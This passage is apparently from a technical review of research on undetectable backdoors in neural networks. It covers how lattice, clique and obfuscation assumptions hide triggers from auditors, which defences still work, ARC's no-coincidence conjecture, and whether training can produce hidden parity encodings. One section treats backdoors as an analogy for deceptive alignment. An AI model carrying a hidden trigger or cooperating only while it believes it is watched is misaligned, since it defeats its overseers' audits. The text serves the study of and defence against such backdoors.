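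The trigger alters about d^(1/c) of an input's d coordinates, where c can be any constant. With a million coordinates and c = 3, it alters about 100. But the secret direction then lies in only 100 dimensions, so a less conspicuous trigger depends on a smaller and easier lattice problem.

The other white-box result concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, again with random weights, whose output depends on whether the average activation exceeds a threshold. The backdoor in these networks is hidden if the planted clique conjecture holds. This conjecture concerns random graphs of n nodes in which each pair is linked with probability one half. According to the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell such a graph from one in which someone has also linked every pair within a group of k nodes, when k grows more slowly than √n. The backdoor can only change answers from negative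 to positive. The paper presents it mainly as evidence that the approach generalises, and sketches a proof that the trigger works.

Both white-box backdoors are replicable, meaning that an observer who sees a single input before and after alteration learns enough to alter any other input. Both results also depend on an untrained hidden layer. In most neural networks, gradient descent changes every layer after random initialization, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive such training.

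### What the key is worth

Undetectability concerns only whether anyone can notice the tampering. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) object that the 2022 definitions leave out how much the key lets its holder do beyond what everyone else already can. They report that the key adds nothing in the random Fourier features construction, because an outsider without it can efficiently find stronger manipulations than it provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

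This contradicts the 2022 paper's claim that the backdoor needs far smaller changes to the input than naturally occurring manipulations do, but it doesn't affect the proof of undetectability. Together, the two results imply that networks of this type without a backdoor are just as easy to manipulate, because a method that let outsiders manipulate only backdoored networks would also be an efficient test for backdoors. An auditor worried about manipulation would therefore have reason to distrust the network whether or not anybody had tampered with it.

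Bogdanov and colleagues include the comparison with outsiders in their definition of a backdoor. Their backdoor also gives a different kind of control, letting the key holder take any input and produce a clearly different one to which the model gives almost the same output. This could matter for a system that decides whether two images match. Let δ₀ be the largest difference in output that the key holder ever has to accept, and let δ₁ be a difference so small that no efficient outsider can find even one such pair of inputs that achieves it. The strength of the backdoor is δ₁/δ₀, and it counts as meaningful only if this ratio is above 1.

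### Hiding from auditors with unlimited computing time

The 2026 theorem protects this backdoor even from auditors who can compute forever. It uses the total variation distance between honest and tampered models, which is the largest advantage that any test, however slow, can have in telling them apart. The theorem applies to feedforward networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a frozen random matrix, with normally distributed entries, that compresses n input numbers into m.
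- The later layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they can neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

For such networks, the distance between honest and tampered models is of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, and proving this requires no unproved assumption. The claim that outsiders cannot match the key holder does assume that lattice problems are hard. It needs a hardness assumption because an outsider with unlimited time could find the key by trying every possibility.

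The statistical guarantee is weaker than the 2022 standard in one respect, because √(m/n) is small but not negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of this order. The test adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, and tampering makes this sum slightly smaller on average. Suppose the layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100. In an untampered model the sum averages 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and tampering lowers the average by about 100. An auditor judging one model would be right a little over 51% of the time, but one who could examine thousands of independently made models from the same trainer could combine the results into strong evidence.

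The constraints exclude many commonly used networks. The standard ReLU isn't bi-Lipschitz because it turns all negative numbers into zero, so the proof for deep networks uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01. The later layers also cannot compress their input, which excludes a typical classifier that ends in ten outputs.

Depth also weakens the guarantee. The proven strength grows as 2^(n/m), which is about 10³⁰ in the example above, but each further layer of leaky ReLU with the usual factor of 0.01 can divide it by 100. With the theorem's other terms at their most favourable and constants ignored, a ten-layer network still has a guaranteed strength of about 10⁷, but a fourteen-layer network has no guarantee.

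The paper's experiments don't test the statistical theorem in the range where it is informative. In one demonstration, on small pictures of clothing, the network's first layer compresses 784 numbers into 256, so √(m/n) is 0.57. The paper leaves the actual distance for this network to future work. Other experiments, on a single layer with 100 inputs, tested several search algorithms against a backdoor with a strength of around a billion. At that strength, the tampered and honest models are no longer statistically close, and the paper only conjectures that efficient auditors still couldn't tell them apart.

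Compressing data with a random matrix is a standard technique because it roughly preserves the distances between points. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, if lattice problems are hard, even an honest matrix of this kind has pairs of inputs with almost identical outputs that no efficient algorithm can find. This is surprising because the hardness comes with an ordinary component of machine learning, whereas cryptographic hardness normally requires exact arithmetic and careful design, and small changes tend to destroy it.

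That makes it more plausible that a network could contain hard problems without anyone designing them. But the hard problem here is finding particular inputs. The activations of a random first layer are weighted sums of the input, and the theorem gives no reason to think they would be unusually hard for probes to read.

### Beyond random first layers

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) uses indistinguishability obfuscation to extend white-box undetectability to any training procedure. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models must then also contain obfuscated circuits. Developers don't currently release models in that form, so an obfuscated circuit would be conspicuous.

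The 2022 white-box proofs compare the suspect weights with a known random distribution. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the main obstacle to covering ordinary trained networks is that those with many layers have no such simple baseline. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the 2026 paper gives a computational undetectability result for pre-trained image classifiers.

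*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the search to convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind language models. It also distinguishes backdoors that pass a selection of existing defences from those with a cryptographic guarantee. The earlier work it reviews includes a backdoor for transformer language models whose trigger no efficient auditor can elicit, even with white-box access. As with the signature-based backdoor, the auditor might still notice that something is there.

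| Models covered | Auditor | What the hiding depends on | What the key holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model | Efficient, black-box | One-way functions exist | Choose the answer by altering any input slightly |
| One hidden layer of random Fourier features | Efficient, white-box | Lattice problems are hard | Flip the answer by altering any input slightly |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Efficient, white-box | Planted clique conjecture | Push a negative answer to positive |
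| Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Unlimited time, white-box, with a small advantage remaining | No unproved assumption | Find a different input with almost the same output |
| Any model, obfuscated after training | Efficient, white-box | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Choose the answer by altering any input slightly |

### Hidden triggers and hidden objectives

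In all of these theorems, a dishonest trainer keeps a secret key outside the model. The model couldn't use the key without the trainer, because if its layers could compute the key efficiently, so could an auditor with a copy of them. The theorems therefore describe a person hiding a backdoor in a model, and give no example of a trained transformer developing one unaided.

In these proofs, the trainer hides control over outputs on rare inputs. The proofs would not apply to a hidden objective that shaped everyday behaviour. Suppose the company secretly trained the bank's model to favour applicants from one district, so that it approved 5% more of them than an honest model would. Testing the model on a few thousand invented applications would reveal the difference. Under the 2022 definition, tampering is detectable if such a test exists. A real auditor might not think to compare districts, but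 no theorem of this kind could guarantee that the auditor would miss the tampering.

The definition also doesn't help when honest training produces the unwanted objective by itself. Train's models would then have the objective too, so a test would have no difference to detect. To cover this case, a theorem would have to compare the model with one known to have the intended objective, and nobody has a procedure that reliably produces such models.

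A model's objective could be hidden in the sense these theorems describe if it stayed dormant until the model received a trigger that auditors cannot efficiently produce, such as a valid digital signature. A model that misbehaved whenever it saw evidence that nobody was watching would not meet this condition if auditors could fake that evidence.

The theorems also apply only to inspection before a trigger appears. The auditor may have the complete model and run it on any input they can find, but they can't find the trigger. Once somebody uses the backdoor, the auditor no longer has to find it, because the model has received it as input. In the signature-based model, the check fails on every ordinary input, so when it first succeeds, some activation must take a value that the auditor has never recorded. The theorems do not rule out that a monitor running at the time could detect that value.

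## Proofs of what a defender can still do

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies how much it helps a defender to see the trigger when someone uses it. The defender receives the complete model and one input, and has to decide whether that input activates a backdoor.

### A game with a random trigger

They define success through a game about a class F of functions that return 0 or 1, such as all networks of a certain size.

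1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

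The defender can read the function's full description, draw more inputs from D and run the function on them. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

Step 2 keeps the attacker from choosing the trigger, as a real attacker would prefer to do, because otherwise f and f* could swap roles. Let F contain the functions that return 1 on exactly one n-bit string, the special string, and 0 on all others, and suppose the attacker sees x* before choosing anything. The attacker can then pick as f the function whose special string is x*, and as f* a function with some other random special string. These functions differ on only two inputs, and replacing f with f* removes a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whether the defender receives f or f*, its special string is random and the input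 that comes with it is unrelated, so no method can beat guessing.

In the actual game, the attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger x*. Because x* is random, it is almost certainly not f's special string, so f returns 0 on x* and f* must return 1. The only function in the class that does so is the one whose special string is x*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function returns 1 on the input it is given, and will almost never be wrong.

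### Unlimited computing time

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways. But every set of four points has a labelling that no line can produce, so the VC dimension of straight lines is 3. For a square, one such labelling is XOR, which separates one diagonal pair of corners from the other.

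For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(dε) )

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". For ever larger classes, the confidence tends to 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d. Rarity protects a trigger from ordinary testing, but here it works against the attacker.

The theorem applies even to very large models. A class needs at least 2ᵈ functions to label d points in every possible way, so if each function can be described in R bits, the class has a VC dimension of at most R. For networks with a billion 16-bit weights, that limit is 16 billion. If a backdoor changed only one in 10¹⁵ of such a network's answers, a defender with unlimited time would win more than 99.9% of the time.

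The defender tries to predict what the original function would have returned on the suspicious input. To do this, the defender draws random inputs, labels them with the function they received, and uses a learning method to predict the suspicious input's label from these examples. A method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 errs with probability at most d/m when it has m − 1 examples. If the function has a backdoor, some of the labels may be altered, so the defender uses only about 1/(5ε) examples, which keeps the chance of including any altered label to about one in five. The defender repeats the prediction many times with fresh examples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from what the function returns.

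With d = 10 and ε = one in a million, each prediction uses about 200,000 examples. After a few thousand repetitions, the defender loses the game at most about 0.015% of the time. Voting makes the errors from altered labels vanish because each repetition uses new examples, but it can't correct predictions that the learning method gets wrong even with clean examples. The result depends on the trigger being random, because the method's error bound is an average over random inputs, and an attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input the method gets wrong.

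The voting idea comes from earlier work on poisoned training data. Christiano and colleagues describe it as regularisation, since it replaces a strange function with a more ordinary one that behaves almost identically. They also prove a slightly weaker result for a defender who does no learning. This defender samples a function h from the class with probability proportional to exp(−m × the fraction of inputs on which h differs from the suspect). Replacing f with f* changes each function's probability by a factor of at most exp(2mε), so a rare trigger has little influence on which function is drawn.

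### Efficient defenders

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time. A defender with less time can instead use any efficient algorithm for learning the class. The algorithm must be able to get the error as low as desired from random examples of any function in the class, whatever the distribution of inputs. Every class that is efficiently learnable in this sense is therefore efficiently defendable.

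Parities are an example. Gaussian elimination learns them quickly from noiseless data, which the defender can produce by running the function. This helps only if both the original and the backdoored function are parities, and a network that merely contains a parity belongs to a much larger class.

Defence can also be easier than learning. In a class of 2ⁿ functions that each behave like a random table, any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose. Yet nobody can learn such a function from examples. In the proof, the functions consult a shared random table too large to write down. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions would give an example without such a table.

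General programs are much harder to defend. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing on the class of all polynomial-size circuits, even with the trigger in hand. In the proof, the original f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, a keyed program whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. The backdoored f* differs from it on x* alone. Two changes lead from one to the other:

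- The first change makes the program look up its output on x* instead of computing it, and replaces the key with one that works everywhere except on x*. The program still returns the same outputs, so obfuscation hides the change.
- The second change flips the stored output. Someone with only the replacement key can't predict the correct output on x*, so they can't tell that the stored one is wrong.

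A monitor could record every intermediate value of such a program and still have no useful evidence about whether the current input was the trigger. But the honest program is obfuscated too, as in the obfuscated backdoors of Kalavasis and colleagues, so a defender who can refuse obfuscated models avoids the problem.

### Reading the mechanism

Decision trees can be defended with much less computation. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and each bit's value determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the inputs are uniformly random, and f and f* differ on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The trigger follows one path through each tree. Any other input that matches the trigger on every bit checked along both paths also gets different outputs from the two trees. If the two paths together checked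 fewer than 60 bits, more than one input in 2⁶⁰ would match, so at least one path must check 30 bits or more.

That path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. In any tree, a random input has a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of reaching a particular leaf at depth 30, so its chance of reaching any of up to 1,000 leaves at that depth or deeper is at most about one in a million. Relative to the original tree, the trigger is a random input, so its path there is almost always shorter. The defender can therefore reject every input whose path checks 30 bits or more. This takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, whereas Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient way to learn such trees from random examples alone.

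They call a defence of this kind mechanistic, because it uses how the function computes its output, without running it on other inputs. Extending the idea to logical formulas is harder. A natural attempt would check a formula gate by gate and flag an input if any gate received a combination of values that is rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It differs from a simple original on exactly one of 2ⁿ inputs, but on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination at least an eighth of the time.

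The trigger therefore causes nothing unusual at any single gate. The rare event can be seen only by looking at the values of many gates together, much as the XOR of two bits can't be determined from either bit alone. Rewriting the formula exposes the event, because a logically equivalent version contains a part that is true for only one random input in 2ⁿ⁻¹. Read's example uses no cryptography, which suggests that a monitor that checks a network's units one at a time could miss a trigger even in a model that nobody had obfuscated. It is an open question whether an efficient defence exists for all polynomial-size formulas.

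Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when subtle cues indicate that it is in training. In the analogy, D is the training distribution, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive model, and x* is an input on which f* stops cooperating. They point out that the random trigger has no counterpart in deceptive alignment, because the circumstances in which a deceptive model misbehaves would come from its architecture and training data and need not resemble a random draw.

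This weakens the predict-and-vote defence in particular, because that defence relies on the trigger being random and relearns the model's behaviour through a process similar to the one that produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might identify the part of a network that detects whether it is in training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, but could much more plausibly produce networks that are obfuscated in a looser sense. A developer would also have information that the defender in the game lacks, including the training data and the full training history. In the obfuscation proof, a defender who had the original key could easily recognise the trigger.

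### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that for some tasks a defender can remove any backdoor without recognising its trigger or learning whether there was a backdoor. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and uses P to compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of those two results. If x = 370, y = 850 and u = 600, the correct results are 970, 250 and 220, and 220 is also the correct sum of 370 and 850 modulo 1,000.

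All three results are right with probability 0.85³, or about 0.61. Errors occasionally cancel, so the final result is right at least that often. If the user repeats the procedure 101 times with new values of u and takes the majority result, that result is wrong about 1% of the time. This works even if P computes 370 + 850 incorrectly, because the user hardly ever asks for that sum directly.

The example works only if the errors are scattered at random. An attacker could make P wrong whenever the first number is 370. This would affect only one input in a thousand, but every attempt to add 370 to something would start with a wrong result. Against a deliberate attacker, each query must be distributed like an ordinary random input, whatever the user's question, and the results together must still determine the answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues achieve this for three kinds of task.

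One kind of learning task has yes-or-no labels that are close to a Fourier-heavy function. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, and it is Fourier-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least some threshold τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits are examples. A suspect model that is accurate enough must give substantial weight to the same parities as the true function, and an algorithm by Goldreich and Levin finds them by querying the model. The defender then discards the model and builds a replacement by estimating the weights of those parities from genuine data. The distribution of possible replacements is almost exactly the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied.

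This shows that an untrusted model can still be useful. Learning a parity from noisy random examples is believed to be infeasible, but someone who can query a mostly correct model can find the parity efficiently. However, the model must be very accurate. For a yes-or-no function of five bits, the smallest possible nonzero weight is 1/16, and the theorem then allows the suspect model to be wrong on at most one input in about 37,000.

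The other two kinds of task have numerical labels that are close to a linear function or a polynomial. For a nearly linear function, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through the input. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the permitted region. The defender gets the suspect model's predictions at both points, extends the line through those predictions to the input, and takes the median over many repetitions. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input coordinates n, and the defender needs no labelled data.

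Extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee a prediction within δ of the right value, the basic method needs a suspect model that is usually accurate to within δ/(20n), where n is the number of coordinates. With 100 coordinates, the model's error must usually be at most 1/2,000 of the error allowed in the prediction. For a polynomial of degree k, the defender uses k + 1 points on the line, and the magnification grows roughly as (nk²)ᵏ.

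In the Fourier-heavy case, the method removes more than triggers, because Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor as any malicious choice among models that are accurate enough. If the bank's loan decisions followed a Fourier-heavy rule, the method would also remove a secret preference for applicants from one district. A preference strong enough to break the accuracy requirement would show up when the bank tested the model on fresh data.

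The two 2024 papers restrict the attacker in opposite ways. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the task and the data, but the trigger is random. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the input, but assume that the attacker doesn't control the task or the data and that these have a known structure. They prove that some such assumption is necessary, at least for a defender with black-box access. If the labels follow no pattern, querying a model reveals nothing about other inputs, and the defender might as well train a new model from scratch.

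Ordinary language tasks are not known to have the structure these theorems require. The theorems assume uniformly distributed inputs, either over all strings of n bits or over a bounded region without gaps or dents. A uniformly random string of words is gibberish, so we can't infer a language model's outputs on such strings from its accuracy on real text. Nobody has shown that the right response to a prompt is close to a linear function, a polynomial of low degree, or a sum of a few parities, and there is no known way to work out the answer to one question from the answers to random other questions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave finding suitable structure in real-world data as an open problem.

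### Verified training, further training and noise

Other defences try to control how the model is made or used. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several of these, and the limits of each, in the 2022 paper where they proved that undetectable backdoors are possible.

One defense is verified training, in which the trainer proves cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm with properly random numbers. The client could supply these numbers, the trainer could prove that they came from the right distribution, or several servers could generate them jointly using a protocol that works if at least one server is honest. Producing the cryptographic proof takes considerably more work than the training itself.

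A more serious limit is that the client has to know which algorithm to ask for. Verified training suits a client who needs only computing power, but many clients also pay for expertise, and a dishonest expert could recommend a procedure with the flaw built in. Even with a valid proof, the agreed procedure could also create an unwanted objective by itself.

A client can also train the delivered model a little further, hoping to break the backdoor with much less training than a new model would need. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can fail, because an attacker can make the signature-based backdoors persist through gradient updates. They leave open whether an attacker can make the white-box backdoors equally persistent.

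The last proposal is to add random noise to many copies of each input and combine the model's outputs. This can stop the backdoor from activating if the noise is somewhat larger than the change that triggers it, so the client needs to know roughly how large that change is. An attacker who knows what kind of noise to expect can design a larger or differently shaped trigger, and removing it may take so much noise that the model becomes useless on ordinary inputs.

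Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that noise fails against an attacker who targets one input and corrupts everything near it. All the noisy copies then fall in the corrupted area, which can be too small to visibly affect the model's accuracy. Their own method avoids this by querying points that are typically far from the input.

### Explanations that would expose hidden structure

A complete explanation of a network's behaviour would have to account for its hidden parts too. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did their work on backdoors, is trying to develop explanations that people might not understand but that a computer could use to detect anomalies or estimate the risk of rare failures. This work assumes that such explanations exist, and *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a 2025 ARC post, states that assumption as a mathematical conjecture.

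The inspiration is the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposed principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't prove it.

ARC's version concerns reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all the strings, each of their outputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros. We would expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. For general n, this chance is about e^(−2ⁿ).

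Some circuits do have the property, for instance one that flips every bit, and the reason is then obvious from its structure. The conjecture is that there is always a reason that a computer can check. More precisely, there is an efficient checking procedure V that receives a circuit and a hint, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some hint of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no hint makes V accept.

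ARC's 99% figure lets V accept some circuits that only look as though they should have the property. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, an accepted hint would prove that the circuit has it, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that equality, which would mean that whenever an efficiently checkable problem has no solution, there is a short proof that none exists.

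ARC supports the conjecture mainly with the intuition behind Gowers's principle, and it took several attempts to state the conjecture exactly. The first version, about ordinary circuits that always output 1, was uninteresting because many random circuits do this anyway and a checker could just try a few inputs. ARC acknowledges that the current version might also have a trivial solution. If the conjecture is true, ARC thinks it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

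One objection is that some coincidences happen by chance. In an online discussion of the conjecture, Hilton replies that one has to count how many coincidences were possible. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen by chance. The principle applies only to coincidences well beyond that number.

The blog post *refuting NCP* says the principle should hold for many compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but not in general. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a follow-up from March 2025, proves that under a plausible extra assumption, even a weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Anyone who finds those stronger versions implausible must then reject either the extra assumption or the conjecture. ARC writes that a refutation might make it lose faith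 in explaining neural networks and change its research direction.

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that a short explanation exists, and an auditor would still have to find it. An obfuscated program, for example, has a short explanation consisting of the original program and the random choices the obfuscator made. A computer could check that explanation by rerunning the obfuscator, but obfuscation is designed to prevent anyone from recovering it from the finished code.

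In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that adversarially obfuscated weights would make the usual analysis hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record new structure as it forms. The training procedure may itself be a good explanation of the weights. For AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without training data, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce every weight.

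Since the 2025 post, ARC has organised much of its work around the "matching sampling principle". This is the conjecture that, for any network architecture, some method can estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would, when accuracy is averaged over random networks of that architecture. The method must not assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For rare triggers, such a method could be far better than testing, because it might estimate the probability of a catastrophic output even if no test had produced one.

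ARC reports an algorithm that beats sampling for simple feedforward networks with random weights. The algorithm starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates statistical summaries of the activations layer by layer. But a network with a hidden mechanism differs from a typical random network, and the estimate would have to account for that mechanism. ARC doesn't yet fully understand how to do this for even one non-trivial example, and the researcher writes that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

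Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of the programme closest to catching a trigger when it is used. It aims to tell whether a model produced a good-looking output for the usual reasons. According to the same post, nobody has turned this aim into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

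## Whether training can produce such encodings

People designed every hidden mechanism in these proofs. Most networks get their mechanisms from gradient descent, which makes many small improvements, and it isn't obvious that small improvements could ever produce a parity over dozens of bits, let alone an encryption scheme. A network that hid a value this way would need one part to encode it and another to decode it. Research on parity has concentrated on decoding, by training networks to compute the parity of input bits.

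### What gradient descent finds by itself

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on random strings of n bits, each labelled with the parity of k secretly chosen bits, and drew fresh strings for every training step. They tested n = 10, 20 and 30 and k = 2, 3 and 4 on 15 network designs, from ordinary networks with one hidden layer to a single neuron with a wave-shaped response. On every problem, each design reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of trials at a suitable learning rate. A small transformer also succeeded but needed larger batches of examples.

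The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, which is close to the limit for learners that use only averages. On longer strings it grew even faster. In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly to 100%. Barak and colleagues reject the explanation that the network guessed at random until it found the right subset. Random guessing would sometimes succeed almost at once, but in a million runs none did. The time to success also depended mostly on the initial weights and very little on which examples came afterwards.

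Their explanation is that the gradient contains a faint trace of the answer from the start. Write the bits as +1 and −1, so that the parity is the product of the secret bits, and take a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. The unit is active when most of the bits are +1. The first update changes the weight on bit i in proportion to the average of

parity × (bit i) × (1 if the unit is active, 0 if not)

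Multiplying the parity by bit i leaves a product of k − 1 bits if bit i belongs to the secret subset, because the bit cancels, and a product of k + 1 bits if it doesn't. A majority vote correlates slightly with a product of a few bits and even less with a product of more, so the weights on the secret bits change more than the others.

For 101 bits and k = 2, the average is about 0.04 in size for the secret bits and 0.0004 for the rest. For k = 4, it is 0.0004 for the secret bits. To distinguish the secret bits' average from random variation, a learner needs about 600 examples for k = 2, 6 million for k = 4 and 6 billion for k = 6.

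Barak and colleagues detected this progress by measuring how far the weights had moved from their initial values. The distance rose during the plateau, and it behaved differently when they trained a network on random labels. A developer who saved copies of the weights throughout training might therefore have some warning before the jump in accuracy, while somebody watching only the accuracy would have none.

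Without help, gradient descent learns parities over a few bits, but an auditor with labelled examples can find these too. Both tasks become impractical as the number of bits, k, grows.

### Learning from worked steps

Training is far more powerful when the data include the steps that lead to the answer. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, split a parity into a tree of two-bit XORs. With eight secret bits, the first four XORs each combine two bits, the next two combine those results in pairs, and the last gives the answer. If the training data include all the intermediate results, a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single update. If the data include only the answers, and the number of secret bits is a fixed fraction of the number of input bits, they prove that slightly inaccurate gradients can prevent any gradient-based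 method from learning the parity within a certain polynomial number of steps. They also cite a proof that stochastic gradient descent can in principle learn parity from answers alone in polynomial time, but that proof uses a network built for the purpose.

The steps help because they divide one large search into many small ones. There are about 145 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 30, but only 435 ways to choose the first pair. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, find a similar gap for an idealised learner biased towards solutions with small weights and little sensitivity to changes in those weights. Their upper bound on its error grows linearly with input length when the learner is trained on the steps, and exponentially when it is not. The order of the steps matters too. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) reports that,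 in experiments with 100-bit strings, the number of examples a transformer needed hardly depended on k when the steps went through the bits in the same order in every example, but grew almost in proportion to k when the order varied.

A network can first learn a computation by writing out its steps, which leaves them visible, and further training can then remove the written steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer transformer to compute the parity of 16 secret bits out of 30. The network initially saw every intermediate result. The researchers then blanked out these results one level of the computation tree at a time, until only the 30 input bits remained. The error jumped at each stage but soon fell back to nearly zero, and the final network computed the parity in a single pass with 100% accuracy on new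 examples.

Huang and colleagues simplified the transformer by assigning each level of the tree to a layer in advance, restricting what each position could attend to, and rounding the weights to whole numbers after every update. Even so, the result shows that a transformer can compute a many-bit parity internally even when it can't learn to do so from answers alone. Their proof covers subsets whose size grows in proportion to the input, so trying every subset quickly becomes infeasible as the input gets longer.

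Yet this network's secret is easy to find with white-box access. A transformer's attention weights determine how much each position draws on every other position. In the trained network, the attention for each intermediate result concentrated on exactly the two values combined to produce it, so anyone who looked at the first layer's attention could list the 16 secret bits.

In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to compute the parity of ten secret bits out of 20, showing it only the final answers and none of the steps. In the first phase of training, only the first bit varied, and the others had a fixed value that didn't affect the answer. Each later phase varied one more bit and let the network produce one more "thought", a list of numbers that it feeds back to itself as input. The network learned all 20 phases almost perfectly. A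 network trained on the same phases without thoughts got steadily worse as the parity grew, and one trained without phases or thoughts stayed at 50% accuracy.

A person cannot read these thoughts directly, because they are activations, not text. But in each phase, a linear layer computes the network's answer from its latest activations, which then become the next thought. A linear probe can therefore read the parity so far from a thought when the network first learns it. This training does not reward concealment, and a readable form is the easiest for the network's later steps to use.

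Gatmiry and colleagues found the same benefit on a different task, deciding which of two points in a 40-point network could be reached from a starting point. A model trained with both the thoughts and the gradual increase in difficulty was right 99.9% of the time, but models trained with only one of the two did no better than guessing. Replacing all the thought vectors except the last with random noise just before the answer barely changed the accuracy. The last vector therefore contained everything the model needed for its answer, which makes it an obvious place for an auditor to look.

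Worked examples can also be too scarce for a model to learn from. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the parity of 50 bits, with no secret subset. A quarter of the training sequences wrote out the running parity bit by bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than ten million sequences, the models still did no better than chance when they always picked the likeliest next token.

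The models had learned the step-by-step method but rarely used it. Let p be the share of sequences that show the steps. After writing the first running parity, a model can continue, with weight p, or stop, with weight (1 − p)/2, because half of the short answers start with the same symbol. Stopping is more likely when p is below one third, which was also roughly the threshold in the experiments.

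Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers then raised the models' accuracy to 100% almost immediately. In the simplest version, the model trains on its own correct responses. Worked responses are right nearly every time and short ones half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a worked response, from 1:3 to 2:3 and then 4:3. One round is enough to pass the one-third threshold.

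Reward can only strengthen behavior the model already shows occasionally. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a task made of a chain of small parities on which fine-tuning followed by standard reinforcement learning fails. The model's chance of producing a complete correct response is exponentially small, so it almost never receives a reward.

### A rule that enters through labels

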